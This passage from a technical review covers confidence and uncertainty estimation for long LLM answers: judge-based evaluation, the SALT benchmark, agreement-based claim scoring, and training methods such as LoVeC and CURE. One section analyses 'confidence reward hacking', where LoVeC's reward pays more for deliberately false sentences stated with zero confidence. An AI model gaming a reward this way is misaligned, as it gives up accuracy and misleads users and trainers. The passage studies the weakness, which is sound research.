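Inaccurate judges nearly reversed the ranking. Errors unrelated to entropy pull an AUROC towards 0.50, so they could not have raised one from 0.67 to 0.96. The judges' errors must therefore be related to entropy. One possible reason is that a strict matching rule mainly accepts standard short answers, which also vary little from sample to sample.

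Across the tests, the highest AUROCs usually fell most when judges' labels replaced human labels. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.92 with human labels, which fell by 0.11 even with good judges. Some loss of this kind is expected, since under the formula above the drop is larger the further the AUROC is from 0.50.

When a judge wrongly rejects a correct answer, it penalizes confidence scores that rated the answer highly and rewards those that rated it low. Wrongly accepting an answer has the opposite effect. Two judges that are equally accurate overall can therefore favour different scores. In the same test of Llama 3.1 8B, a word-overlap rule seemed to penalize stated confidence the most, while GPT-5.4-mini seemed to penalize sequence likelihood more.

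Ilia and Aziz recommend using a sample of human labels to check whether a judge ranks the confidence scores in the same order as people do. Even judges that matched human labels well differed considerably on this. The study covered only short answers, but judging the claims in a long answer is unlikely to be easier.

### Long answers that need no judge

Amit and colleagues avoid the problem with the structured tasks that they gave to 55 models. The tasks form a benchmark called SALT, in which each prompt has exactly one correct long answer, so there is no need for a judge. The main results use six tasks with 1,748 prompts:

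| Task | What the model has to write | Items to check |
|---|---|---|
| DNA translation | The partner of each letter in a DNA sequence | 28,972 |
| Kronecker product | Each entry of one matrix times each entry of another | 8,618 |
| First-order logic | The truth values that follow from given formulas | 8,410 |
| Words collection | All words of one kind in a passage, in order | 6,000 |
| Code | The output of a Python function | 1,934 |
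| Matrix multiplication | The entries of the product | 863 |

For each answer, a program compares every item with the correct item at the same position.

Pooling items from all answers can hide how poorly confidence scores rank the items within a single answer, where AUROC for many models was only 0.45 to 0.7. Suppose one answer has nine correct items out of ten, all with a confidence of 0.9, and another has two correct out of ten, all at 0.4. The pooled AUROC is 0.85 because most of the correct items are in the answer with higher confidence. Within each answer it is 0.50, so the confidence scores can't help a reader find the errors in either one.

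Neither splitting nor judging can explain the weak ranking, and neither can wording, as it might in a biography, because each item in SALT has only one accepted form. Token probabilities themselves often fail to show which item is wrong. Their advantage on whole lines, such as matrix rows, was small for DNA and much larger for words collection.

Under exact marking, however, if a model skips one letter of a DNA sequence and continues correctly, most of the later letters count as wrong because they are all out of place. The model may well have been right to be confident in those letters. When Amit and colleagues realigned the answers to allow for skipped items, precision (the share of written items that are correct) rose, especially in the logic task. They give these shifts as one possible reason for the weak ranking of single items.

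### Which scores worked best, and what reasoning changed

Scores based on token probabilities did significantly better, for both ranking and calibration, than the confidence models gave when asked, including stated percentages and P(True). The best score for ranking was an item's sequence log-likelihood, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. This sum is usually lower for longer numbers, which may also be harder to compute. Exact marking does not favor short items, so length could be real evidence of an error here rather than a bias shared by the score and the marking.

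Replacing each score with the accuracy observed for similar scores gave the lowest ECE but made the ranking worse, because similar scores became identical.

Reasoning also improved ECE but worsened AUROC when Amit and colleagues compared instruction-tuned models with reasoning models of the same design and size. The reasoning models' precision was about 78% higher in relative terms. The sizes of the ECE and AUROC changes are uncertain. The main results show ECE improving by 61% and AUROC falling by 23%, while a further analysis gives median changes of about 16% and 5%.

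Higher precision statistically explained all of the improvement in ECE, much as extra correct answers did for the model that Damani and colleagues trained for correctness alone. The cause of the weaker ranking is unknown, but reasoning may remove the errors that were easiest to detect and leave the ones the model is confident about.

### How errors spread through an answer

When 15% of the earlier items were wrong, the next item was correct only about half the time. Skipped items may partly explain this, since one omission can make a long run of later items count as wrong. Amit and colleagues edited the models' DNA answers, and that experiment is stronger evidence that errors cause more errors, though it covers only that task.

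The same experiment suggests that the whole preceding answer matters, not only its most recent part. The share of correct letters among all earlier ones had about twice the effect of the share among the last ten. Accuracy also fell as the answer grew, even after adjusting for earlier errors, but 95% of this fall had happened by about the 67th letter. Amit and colleagues did not vary length experimentally, so its effect is less certain than the effect of the edits.

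### From matrices to biographies

SALT tests a different ability from the one needed to write biographies. Its prompts contain nearly everything the model needs, so errors come from miscalculating, miscopying or losing track. In a biography, a model may never have learned the fact, and its token probabilities could reflect this missing knowledge better or worse than they reflect arithmetic mistakes.

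Amit and colleagues checked whether the confidence scores that did best on SALT also did best elsewhere. For whole lines, the scores ranked in a fairly similar order on SALT and on AIME, a mathematics competition, with correlations of 0.68 for AUROC and 0.74 for ECE. The order was much less similar on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects. SALT's results are therefore a poor basis for choosing a confidence score for factual writing. They also don't cover agreement between sampled answers, the kind of score Bouchard and colleagues mainly used on biographies.

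## Scoring claims by agreement across sampled answers

Two sampled biographies rarely make the same set of claims, so semantic confidence doesn't work for whole biographies. One can instead count how many other sampled answers to the same request support each claim in an answer. If nine of ten other biographies give Kepler's birth year as 1571, that year is probably right. If every biography gives a different year, at most one of those years is right.

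### Answers that don't mention the claim

Suppose a biography states that Kepler moved to Prague in 1600. Of ten further samples, six support the claim, one gives a different year and three don't mention the move. The score depends on what one does with the three silent samples:

| Treatment of silence | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Silence is doubt | 6 of 10 support the claim | 0.60 |
| Silence is no evidence | 6 of the 7 that mention it support it | 0.86 |
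| Silence is as good as support | 9 of 10 don't contradict it | 0.90 |

A sample may omit a true but minor fact because a short biography has no room for everything. But a model that made up a detail once is unlikely to make up the same one again, so a detail's absence from other samples can also suggest that it is false. An invented prize that no other sample mentions scores 0 under the first treatment, has no score under the second, and scores 1.00 under the third.

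### Comparing a claim with whole answers

The simplest method gives an entailment model a sampled answer and a claim. The model returns three probabilities that add up to 1: that the answer supports the claim ($p_e$), contradicts it ($p_c$) or does neither. With $m$ sampled answers $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the confidence in claim $s$ is

$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\eta(y_j, s), \qquad \eta = p_e \;\;\text{or}\;\; \frac{p_e}{p_e+p_c} \;\;\text{or}\;\; 1-p_c$$

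The first choice of $\eta$ counts a silent answer as doubt, and the last counts it as support. *LUQ* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper with the same lead author as *Atomic Calibration*, introduced the middle one. Silent answers still affect its score, although it appears to ignore them. If the entailment model gives a silent answer probabilities of 0.03 for support, 0.01 for contradiction and 0.96 for neither, the answer contributes 0.75. With the first two probabilities swapped, it would contribute 0.25. The claim about Prague could therefore score anything from 0.60 to 0.90, depending on small probabilities that may mean very little.

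Bouchard and colleagues tested all three choices on five models and two sets of questions. Counting a claim's absence from another answer as evidence against it ranked claims best in all ten combinations. For GPT-4o's biographies, the AUROC was 0.72 with $p_e$, 0.68 with the LUQ formula and 0.63 with $1-p_c$. So claims that a model leaves out of its other answers tend to be the false ones.

The original LUQ works on sentences and produces one uncertainty score for the whole request:

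1. Split every answer into sentences, including the original one.
2. Score each sentence against each of the other answers.
3. Average these scores to get a confidence $C(x, r_i)$ for each answer $r_i$.
4. Average the remaining doubt over the original answer and the $n$ samples:

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=0}^{n}\bigl(1 - C(x, r_i)\bigr)$$

Zhang and colleagues split the text because older methods compared whole answers, and long answers on one subject nearly always look similar. They measured the correlation between uncertainty and the share of true claims in biographies written by six models, where a perfect score would be −1. LUQ's correlation ranged from −0.60 for GPT-4 to −0.85 for Gemini 1.0 Pro. On the three open-weight models it ranged from −0.72 to −0.78, compared with −0.51 to −0.59 for semantic entropy over whole answers. When each model except GPT-4 skipped the 15% of requests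 with the highest uncertainty, the share of true claims in its remaining answers rose by five to seven percentage points. GPT-4 already refused about 13% of the requests, which may be why its remaining answers differed little in uncertainty.

A variant called LUQ-Atomic scores short claims instead of sentences. It strengthened the correlation for every model, by 0.02 to 0.06. Part of this improvement may come from how the test was set up, since ChatGPT split the answers into claims both for LUQ-Atomic and for the checker that supplied the labels.

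### Matching each sentence to its closest counterpart

Entailment models are less accurate when one of the two texts is long. LUQ-Pair therefore compares a sentence with every sentence $s'$ in a sampled answer and keeps the best match:

$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\;\max_{s' \in y_j}\;\eta(s', s)$$

This improved LUQ's correlations by only 0.01 to 0.03, and it needs many more comparisons. With 25 claims per answer and ten samples, matching every claim to its closest counterpart takes 10 × 25², or 6,250, comparisons. Bouchard and colleagues judged that this required too much computation and matched only sentences.

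The choice of $\eta$ matters even more here. Keeping the sentence with the highest value of $1-p_c$ gave an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.50 on science and geography questions, no better than chance. This is probably because nearly every answer contains a sentence on another topic. That sentence doesn't contradict the claim, so the maximum is close to 1 whether the claim is true or false.

### A graph of claims and answers

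Plain agreement gives the same score to any two claims with equal support. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, separate such claims by looking at the company they keep. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Sample several answers and split them into claims.
2. Merge the claims into one list without duplicates.
3. Draw a graph with a node for each claim and each answer, and link a claim to every answer that supports it.
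4. Score each claim by how central its node is.

The number of links a claim has, divided by the number of answers, is plain agreement. The measure that worked best was closeness, which is high when a claim is few steps away from all the other nodes. In the version that Bouchard and colleagues use, $m$ is the number of answers, $k$ the number of claims and $d(s,v)$ the number of steps from claim $s$ to node $v$:

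$$\text{closeness}(s) = \frac{m + 2(k-1)}{\sum_{v \neq s} d(s,v)}$$

The numerator is the smallest possible sum of distances, one step to each answer and two to each other claim, so a claim that every answer supports scores 1. Take three invented answers, A, B and C, that make five claims about Kepler between them:

| Claim | Answers that support it | Agreement | Sum of distances | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
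| born in 1571 | A, B, C | 1.00 | 11 | 1.00 |
| was German | A, B | 0.67 | 15 | 0.73 |
| worked in Prague | A, B | 0.67 | 15 | 0.73 |
| taught in Graz | A | 0.33 | 17 | 0.65 |
| born in Vienna | C | 0.33 | 21 | 0.52 |

Each of the last two claims has support from only one answer. Answer A supports the claim about Graz and otherwise agrees with B, while C supports the claim about Vienna and has little in common with A or B. The claim about Graz therefore scores higher. It is true, and the claim about Vienna is false.

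Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B on 100 biographies and on paragraphs about 100 other subjects. With ten samples, closeness had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.90, compared with 0.76 to 0.85 for plain agreement. The gain for a given model and dataset was 0.02 to 0.05. In all six tests, closeness with five samples beat agreement with ten. False claims were further from the other claims in the graph. Some of the gain may come from breaking ties, because agreement over ten samples can take only eleven values. Adding the model's stated confidence to the agreement score also breaks ties, and that helped in most of the tests.

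### Turning a claim into a question

Silence disappears as a problem if one asks about the fact directly. Farquhar and colleagues first considered having the model rewrite each sentence of a biography several times, but one version might describe the person's family and the next a profession. They used questions instead, to extend semantic entropy from short answers to paragraphs:

1. Split the paragraph into factual claims.
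2. For each claim, have a language model write six questions to which the claim could be the answer.
3. Ask the original model each question three times, showing it the request and the text that came before the claim.
4. Compute the semantic entropy of the three replies together with the original claim.
5. Average over the questions:

$$U(s) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{q=1}^{6}\text{SE}\bigl(\{s, a_{q1}, a_{q2}, a_{q3}\}\bigr)$$

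The score is zero if all the replies agree with the claim and 1.39 nats if all four texts differ for every question. The researchers gave a question the maximum entropy if more than half the replies to it contained a word such as "unknown" or "unclear".

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people with little written about them online. They labelled 150 claims by hand and found 45 wrong. The method ranked claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, and better than a version of P(True) that showed GPT-4 the sampled replies. They identify writing good questions as the main source of errors.

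### All four families in one test

Bouchard and colleagues compared the families on the same answers. Five models wrote 500 biographies each and answered 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains, with ten further samples per question. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers, wrote the questions and checked each claim against the subject's Wikipedia article. Because Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the five models tested, the researchers had GPT-4o relabel a sample. The two models' labels matched on 89% to 92% of claims, and no less often when Gemini 2.5 Flash had written the answer.

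The table shows the AUROC of the best score in each family for ranking claims. "Science" includes the questions about mountains.

| Model | Whole answers, biographies | Graph, biographies | Questions, biographies | Whole answers, science | Graph, science | Questions, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
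| GPT-4o mini | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Comparing claims with whole answers matched the graph's performance to within 0.01. Bouchard and colleagues did not find the clear advantage for closeness that Jiang and colleagues had reported. Jiang and colleagues had scored claims pooled from five answers, including many that appeared in only one answer, whereas Bouchard and colleagues scored the claims of a single answer. A graph may help less when there are fewer isolated claims to sort out. Stated confidence, which the models chose from six phrases between "no chance" and "almost certain", had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.69.

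All the methods ranked claims less well on the science questions. Some of this may be due to the labels, because the checker had to reject any claim that the Wikipedia article didn't contain, even a true one.

Calibration was mediocre. Agreement with whole answers, where an answer counted against any claim it didn't mention, had an ECE of 0.10 to 0.15 on biographies and 0.14 to 0.17 on science. For GPT-4o, stated confidence was better calibrated, at 0.09 and 0.11, but ranked claims much less well. Some graph scores had an ECE of about 0.7, including PageRank, which measures how often a random walk along the links would visit each node. PageRank values add up to 1 over the whole graph, so every claim gets a number near zero. On Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, where 72% of claims were true, PageRank had an ECE of 0.71 but an AUROC of 0.77, so its scores contain nearly as much information as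 the better-calibrated ones.

Ranking claims is enough for deleting doubtful ones. When the researchers removed the lower-scoring half of the claims in these biographies, the share of true claims rose from 0.72 to about 0.90. But the deletion removed more true claims than false ones. Out of every 100 claims, 72 were true at first, and about 45 of the 50 that remained were true, so about 27 true claims and 23 false ones were removed. Bouchard and colleagues also warn that the edited answer looks more certain than the original, since the reader no longer sees which parts were in doubt. Choosing a cut-off that guarantees a target error rate takes further statistical work.

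### Why questions failed on short claims

Question-based scores rarely had an AUROC above 0.65 in this comparison, although they had worked for Farquhar and colleagues. Bouchard and colleagues blame the small size of the claims, as in the example of Katherine Ryan's five professions. Rewording the question doesn't help there, because asking who worked as an actor allows thousands of correct replies and "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" gives the claim away. Farquhar and colleagues had split their biographies into larger claims, each with several facts. Question-based scores also did better on biographies with whole sentences, where their AUROC was 0.65 to 0.69, than with short claims, where it was 0.62 to 0.65, even though sentences were harder to rank with other methods.

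Another difference between the procedures could matter as much. Bouchard and colleagues wrote one question per claim and compared the replies only with each other. If a biography says that Kepler was born in Graz, but the model names Weil der Stadt every time it is asked where he was born, the replies agree perfectly and the false claim gets a confidence of 1.00. Farquhar and colleagues would have included the original claim in the comparison. With three replies, the correct answers would form one group and the claim another, giving an entropy of 0.56 nats and making the claim look doubtful. Nobody has tested which of these differences explains the gap.

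### Whole answers and the failure of sequence probability

Averaging the claim scores gives a score for the whole answer. On biographies, this score correlated with the share of true claims at 0.56 to 0.73 when claims were scored by agreement with whole answers, and at 0.57 to 0.74 when they were scored by closeness. Bouchard and colleagues also tested the length-normalised likelihood, which needs no extra samples. Its correlation was 0.56 for GPT-4o mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o, but only 0.03 for both Gemini models.

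They don't explain the difference. The Gemini 2.5 models reason before they answer by default, so they may settle the facts before the answer begins. The token probabilities would then mostly reflect how predictable the wording is, much as the letter of a multiple-choice answer becomes nearly certain after reasoning that argues for it. Whatever the cause, a score based on token probabilities can be useful for one model and worthless for another, so it needs testing on each.

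On the science questions, the best way to treat silence was reversed. Averages of $1-p_c$ correlated with the share of true claims at 0.34 to 0.58, compared with 0.09 to 0.50 for averages of $p_e$. A model could write hundreds of true things about gold, so two accurate answers may overlap very little. Low support may therefore reflect a broad subject rather than the model's uncertainty about it. This matters less within one answer, because all the claims share the same subject.

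### What the methods cost

For an answer with 25 claims and ten samples, comparing each claim with whole sampled answers takes 11 extra calls to a language model, ten to write the samples and one to split the original answer into claims. The graph method takes about 31, because the model also has to split every sample and merge its claims with the rest. It also needs about 750 entailment comparisons instead of 250. Asking one question per claim and sampling six replies to each takes 176 calls. With the six questions and 18 replies per claim that Farquhar and colleagues used, it would take about 500.

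A few samples are often enough. In tests by Bouchard and colleagues, going from one sample to three raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.07, but going beyond five added less than 0.01. When claim-level methods are similarly accurate, the one that needs the least computation is therefore the sensible default.

### Errors that every sample repeats

If all ten samples repeat a false claim, agreement gives it full confidence, and neither a graph nor a set of questions will reveal the error. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites a study by Tan and colleagues that isolated single questions on which the main answer and all fifteen samples gave the same wrong answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 on these errors and 0.88 on inconsistent ones. The low figure is no surprise, but it is more worrying that these errors did not become rarer in larger models.

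Reasoning may make the problem worse. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* compares repeated samples from the same models with reasoning on and off, and finds that reasoning makes errors more consistent. It also cites a test on GPQA Diamond in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed.

Asking a second company's model is of limited help because different companies' models tend to make some of the same mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) looked at 15 GPQA questions that both GPT-4.1 and a Claude Haiku model got wrong. The two models chose the same wrong option on ten of them (67%), when chance would predict 31%. The sample is tiny, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same tendency more widely. Models' errors coincided more often when the models were accurate, or when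 they shared a developer or a base architecture. These studies used questions with short or multiple-choice answers, so the rate of shared errors among claims in long answers is still unknown.

### Recalibrating agreement on labelled claims

An agreement score of 0.60 need not mean a 60% chance of being true, but labelled claims can show what it does mean. One collects answers to typical requests, has people or a checked judge label the claims, and records how many samples support each. The observed share of true claims then replaces the raw score. With 500 invented labels and ten samples per answer:

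| Supporting samples | Labelled claims | True claims | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 100 | 35 | 0.35 |
| 3 to 5 | 80 | 48 | 0.60 |
| 6 to 8 | 120 | 96 | 0.80 |
| 9 or 10 | 200 | 186 | 0.93 |

The claim about Kepler's move to Prague, which six sampled answers support, would get 0.80. A claim that every sampled answer supports now gets 0.93 instead of 1.00, which allows for repeated errors on average but still can't identify them. The estimates are rough. The 0.80 is based on 120 claims and would have a margin of error of about 0.07 even if those claims were independent. Claims from the same answer are not independent, so the correction should be tested on claims from different requests than those used to fit it.

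With few labels, a smooth curve is safer than separate groups. Logistic regression can also learn from the labels how to treat silence. If $n_s$ samples support a claim and $n_c$ contradict it, one fits

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta_s n_s + \beta_c n_c$$

With a fixed number of samples, those that neither support nor contradict the claim are silent on it. The two fitted weights then measure how much better support is than silence and how much worse contradiction is than silence, so nobody has to choose between the scores of 0.60 and 0.86 in advance.

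A correction like this is specific to one model, one scoring method and one kind of request. Bouchard and colleagues ran a related test on Llama 4, choosing a cut-off for accepting claims on one dataset and applying it to the other. They measured the result by F1, which combines the share of accepted claims that are true with the share of true claims accepted. Moving the cut-off between datasets lowered F1 by at most 0.03 at the claim level. This is weak evidence that a correction fitted on biographies would hold for science, because about 73% of the science claims were true. Accepting every science claim would give an F1 of about 0.85, and even the cut-offs tuned on that dataset reached only 0.84. Switching the scoring method lowered F1 more. On biographies, a cut-off tuned for closeness gave an F1 of 0.76 when applied to agreement with whole answers, compared with 0.84 for one tuned on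 that score and about 0.81 for accepting every claim.

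## Training models to state confidence for each sentence or claim

Scoring the claims in an answer by agreement takes about ten more samples, a second model to split the answer into claims, and hundreds of comparisons. A model that states its confidence as it writes needs none of this, because it generates the answer once and adds only a few tokens for each score.

Without specific training, models are bad at stating how confident they are. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models' confidence in their own answers was largely independent of whether the answers were correct. Models gave some wrong answers almost no confidence when a user proposed them, but up to 60% when they had given the same answers themselves. Several groups have therefore trained models to express confidence within long answers. They used open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, so nobody knows how well these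 methods would work on the largest current models.

### A number after every sentence

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained models to end each sentence with a whole number from 0 (very likely incorrect) to 10 (very likely correct). The procedure has four steps:

1. The original model writes a paragraph about each of several thousand subjects from WildHallu.
2. A fact-checker, which is another language model with search results to consult, rates the accuracy of each sentence from 0 to 10.
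3. The model trains on its own paragraphs with the fact-checker's ratings inserted as confidence scores. This teaches it the format.
4. The model trains further by one of two methods, direct preference optimization (DPO) or group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

For DPO, Zhang and colleagues made two copies of each paragraph. The preferred copy has the fact-checker's ratings, and the rejected copy has the same sentences with random wrong ratings. The training raises the probability of the preferred copy relative to the rejected one.

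In GRPO, the model writes several new answers to the same prompt, and each receives a reward. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Here the model can change its sentences as well as its scores. The reward is based on the logarithmic score, averaged over the $n$ sentences:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[f_i \log c_i + (1-f_i)\log(1-c_i)\bigr]$$

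$c_i$ is the model's score for sentence $i$ and $f_i$ is the fact-checker's rating, both divided by 10. The published code rescales this score, stretches it to widen the gap between good and bad results, and adds a small bonus for accurate sentences. For a single sentence that the fact-checker rates as completely true or completely false, the rewards are:

| Sentence | Confidence | Logarithmic score | Reward in the code |
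|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.9 | −0.11 | 32.4 |
| False | 0.9 | −2.30 | 17.2 |
| True | 0.5 | −0.69 | 28.5 |
| False | 0.5 | −0.69 | 27.0 |

Raising the confidence from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 3.9 points if the sentence is true and subtracts 9.8 if it is false. A false sentence with a confidence of 10 out of 10 scores −31.6. The stretching makes the rule slightly improper, because a sentence with an 88% chance of being true has the highest expected score at a confidence of 0.90, but this hardly matters on a scale with steps of 0.1.

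More seriously, a model can earn a higher reward by answering wrongly on purpose and stating low confidence, as it can with some rewards for short answers. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this "confidence reward hacking", shows that it can happen on practical datasets, and lists LoVeC among the methods that treat accuracy as secondary. In LoVeC's code, a deliberately false sentence with a confidence of zero earns a reward of 31.6, while an honest sentence with a 90% chance of being true earns 30.9 on average.

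Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of such behaviour and found none. After GRPO, the average accuracy rating on WildHallu was 0.73, compared with 0.72 for the original model, and the answers were only about 3% shorter. They trained the model for a single pass over the data, with a penalty for moving far from the original model, and longer training might give a different result.

The ratings also make the scores ambiguous. "Kepler was born in Graz in 1571" has the right year but the wrong place, so a fact-checker might rate it 5. A model should then write 5 if it assigns a probability near 1 to the year and near 0 to the place, but also if it assigns a probability of 0.5 to the whole sentence being true.

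### Two ways to test the scores

In free-form tagging, the model writes its own answer along with the scores. This is how someone would use the model, but different models write different sentences, so their results are hard to compare. In iterative tagging, every model scores the same fixed text one sentence at a time, with the earlier sentences and its scores for them in its context.

The table shows results for iterative tagging with Llama 3 8B. The error is a version of ECE for ratings between 0 and 1, and the correlation measures how well the scores rank sentences by accuracy. LUQ, the agreement method from the previous section, has the same lead author as iterative tagging. The models trained only on WildHallu, so Bios (biographies) and PopQA (people, cities, films and companies) test whether the training carries over.

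| Confidence score | WildHallu: error | Correlation | Bios: error | Correlation | PopQA: error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, asked to rate each sentence | 22.1% | 0.13 | 25.3% | 0.11 | 22.1% | 0.18 |
| LUQ | 21.5% | 0.57 | 29.5% | 0.64 | 23.2% | 0.63 |
| Format training only | 15.2% | 0.51 | 25.8% | 0.56 | 25.9% | 0.53 |
| DPO | 5.0% | 0.60 | 7.3% | 0.66 | 1.7% | 0.63 |
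| GRPO | 2.5% | 0.57 | 4.2% | 0.65 | 6.2% | 0.63 |

In free-form tagging, the two trained versions had errors of 4% to 11% and correlations of 0.62 to 0.69.

LoVeC's large advantage over LUQ is in calibration, but the comparison is uneven because LoVeC was trained on thousands of labelled paragraphs, while LUQ's raw scores were not adjusted at all. Fitting LUQ's scores to the same labels would probably remove much of its calibration error. The two are nearly equal at ranking, which is a fairer comparison. LoVeC's main benefit is speed. On 792 WildHallu prompts, a version based on Gemma 2 9B finished about 20 times faster than LUQ.

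Averaging the LoVeC and LUQ scores raised the correlation by about 0.05, so sampling still detects some errors that a single pass misses. Calibration also transferred less reliably with Gemma. On PopQA, the GRPO version had an error of 18.1% in iterative tagging, compared with 15.1% for LUQ.

Format training did worse than the other two methods, possibly because cross-entropy treats the scores as unrelated labels. If the right score is 10, it penalizes 9 as much as 0, whereas the GRPO reward gives partial credit for a near miss. In one example, after a true sentence about a Cambridge college, the GRPO model's scores, ranked from most to least probable, ran in order from 10 down to 0. The five most probable scores from the model with only format training were 10, 0, 1, 4 and 8. But ignoring the order of the scores can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues also tried format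 training with a loss that rewards near misses, and it made calibration worse.

Individual scores can still be badly wrong. In a paragraph about *Daubert*, a US Supreme Court case on expert evidence, the DPO model gave a 5 to the false claim that every state had to adopt the ruling. It gave an 8 to the false claim that a panel of scientific advisers now evaluates such evidence, although three sentences later it correctly said that the trial judge does this.

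### Claims and confidence inside the reasoning

A confidence score for a whole sentence doesn't show which detail is doubtful, so *Think Through Uncertainty* trains a model to list separate claims. In its method, CURE, the model first reasons about the question and comments on how sure it is of each fact. The model then writes a numbered list of claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. The final answer uses only claims with a confidence of at least 0.8 and shows the score beside each one. Because the model writes the list itself, CURE doesn't need a separate claim extractor, but the reasoning and the list make the output longer than the answer alone.

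The training has three stages:

1. **Form.** The model imitates examples in the right format, in which a larger model has corrected the confidences using VeriScore's labels. Supported claims get more than 0.8, inconclusive ones about 0.5 and unsupported ones close to zero. GRPO then rewards claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with the reasoning.
2. **Calibration.** The model writes four outputs per prompt. The larger model takes the one with the worst Brier score and corrects its confidences, leaving the claims as they are. DPO trains the model to prefer the corrected version.
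3. **Factuality.** GRPO rewards true claims, but the update skips the tokens that express confidence, so the model has no direct incentive to change them.

In the third stage, an output with $N$ claims gets the reward

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}(z_k - 0.6)$$

where $z_k$ is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. A claim with probability $p$ of being true adds $p - 0.6$ on average, so the model gains by including a claim only if it is more than 60% likely to be true.

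### Why a combined reward pushes confidence up

It would be simpler to train for truth and calibration together. The paper tried this with a reward that adds a Brier term for each claim's confidence $p_k$:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\bigl[z_k + 1 - (z_k - p_k)^2 - 0.6\bigr]$$

As with the RLCR reward for short answers, the model still maximizes its expected reward on any given claim by stating the true probability that the claim is correct. Yet about 95% of the model's confidence scores ended up above 0.9.

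One reason is that GRPO compares whole outputs, which contain different claims. Suppose output A contains ten claims, nine of them true, and all ten have a confidence of 1. Output B also contains ten claims, of which seven are true and have a confidence of 1, and three are false and have a confidence of 0.

| Output | True claims | False claims | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 × 1.4 | 1 × (−0.6) | 12.0 |
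| B | 7 × 1.4 | 3 × 0.4 | 11.0 |

A gets a higher reward than B because it has more true claims, even though B's confidence is perfect and A's doesn't distinguish true claims from false ones. GRPO then makes everything in A more likely, including its full confidence in a false claim.

The other reason is that the incentive to be calibrated weakens as the model improves. Once 90% of claims are true, the Brier penalty averages 0.10 per claim if the model gives every claim a confidence of 1, and 0.09 if it gives every claim 0.9. That difference is easily obscured by the much larger differences in how many claims are true.

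Comparing 16 outputs per prompt instead of four raised AUROC only from 0.608 to 0.620, while training in stages reached 0.667. The paper's case against the combined reward depends on this difference in ranking. The best combined version had almost as good an ECE as the staged one (0.143 against 0.136), and all but one of the combined versions had a Brier score close to or better than the staged version's 0.195.

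### Better accuracy, mixed calibration

The next table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B at each stage on biographies and on FactBench, a set of prompts that tend to produce false claims.

| Stage completed | FactBench: ECE | AUROC | Biographies: true claims | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (token probabilities) | 0.162 | 0.541 | 45.7% | 0.124 | 0.691 |
| Imitating examples | 0.137 | 0.563 | 51.5% | 0.361 | 0.620 |
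| Rewards for form | 0.157 | 0.605 | 49.2% | 0.438 | 0.618 |
| Calibration | 0.159 | 0.648 | 64.7% | 0.195 | 0.688 |
| Factuality | 0.136 | 0.667 | 65.9% | 0.189 | 0.676 |

On FactBench, AUROC rose from little better than chance to 0.667, while ECE improved only slightly. On biographies, the share of true claims rose by 20 percentage points, but ECE seems to have worsened from 0.124 to 0.189.

That last comparison is misleading because the first row uses a different kind of score. The original model stated no confidence, so the paper calculated it from each claim's token probabilities. The other rows use stated confidence. Among those rows, calibration training cut the ECE on biographies by more than half compared with the earlier stages.

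The paper attributes the original model's low ECE on biographies to uniformly low confidence in claims that were mostly wrong, which would produce a low ECE without much ability to distinguish correct claims from incorrect ones. This doesn't fit the original model's AUROC of 0.691, which means its token probabilities ranked biographical claims slightly better than CURE's final scores did. Training made the biographical claims more accurate, but the stated confidence was no better than the confidence already calculable from the original model.

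The calibration stage also raised accuracy, by 15 points on biographies and from 78.1% to 82.5% on FactBench, although its training pairs differed only in confidence. The paper presents this as evidence that modelling uncertainty helps a model write accurately. If accuracy was measured after applying the 0.8 cut-off, some of the gain could also come from more false claims scoring below it.

### Uncertainty in words

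Confidence scores after every sentence are easy for software to process but tiresome to read. In *LoGU*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models to write sentences such as "I am not sure when she was born" instead of guessing a date. They used GPT-4o to split the model's answers into claims, check them, and rewrite some of the false ones as statements of uncertainty. They first trained the model to imitate these revised answers. They then used DPO to train it to prefer the revised answers to the originals, and to prefer the originals to versions that hedged true claims and stated false ones without hedging.

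On biographies by Mistral 7B, the share of definite claims that were true rose from 38.8% to 65.4%. The average number of claims per biography shows how:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Uncertain | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.7 | 27.9 | none | 401 |
| After both stages | 12.3 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 256 |

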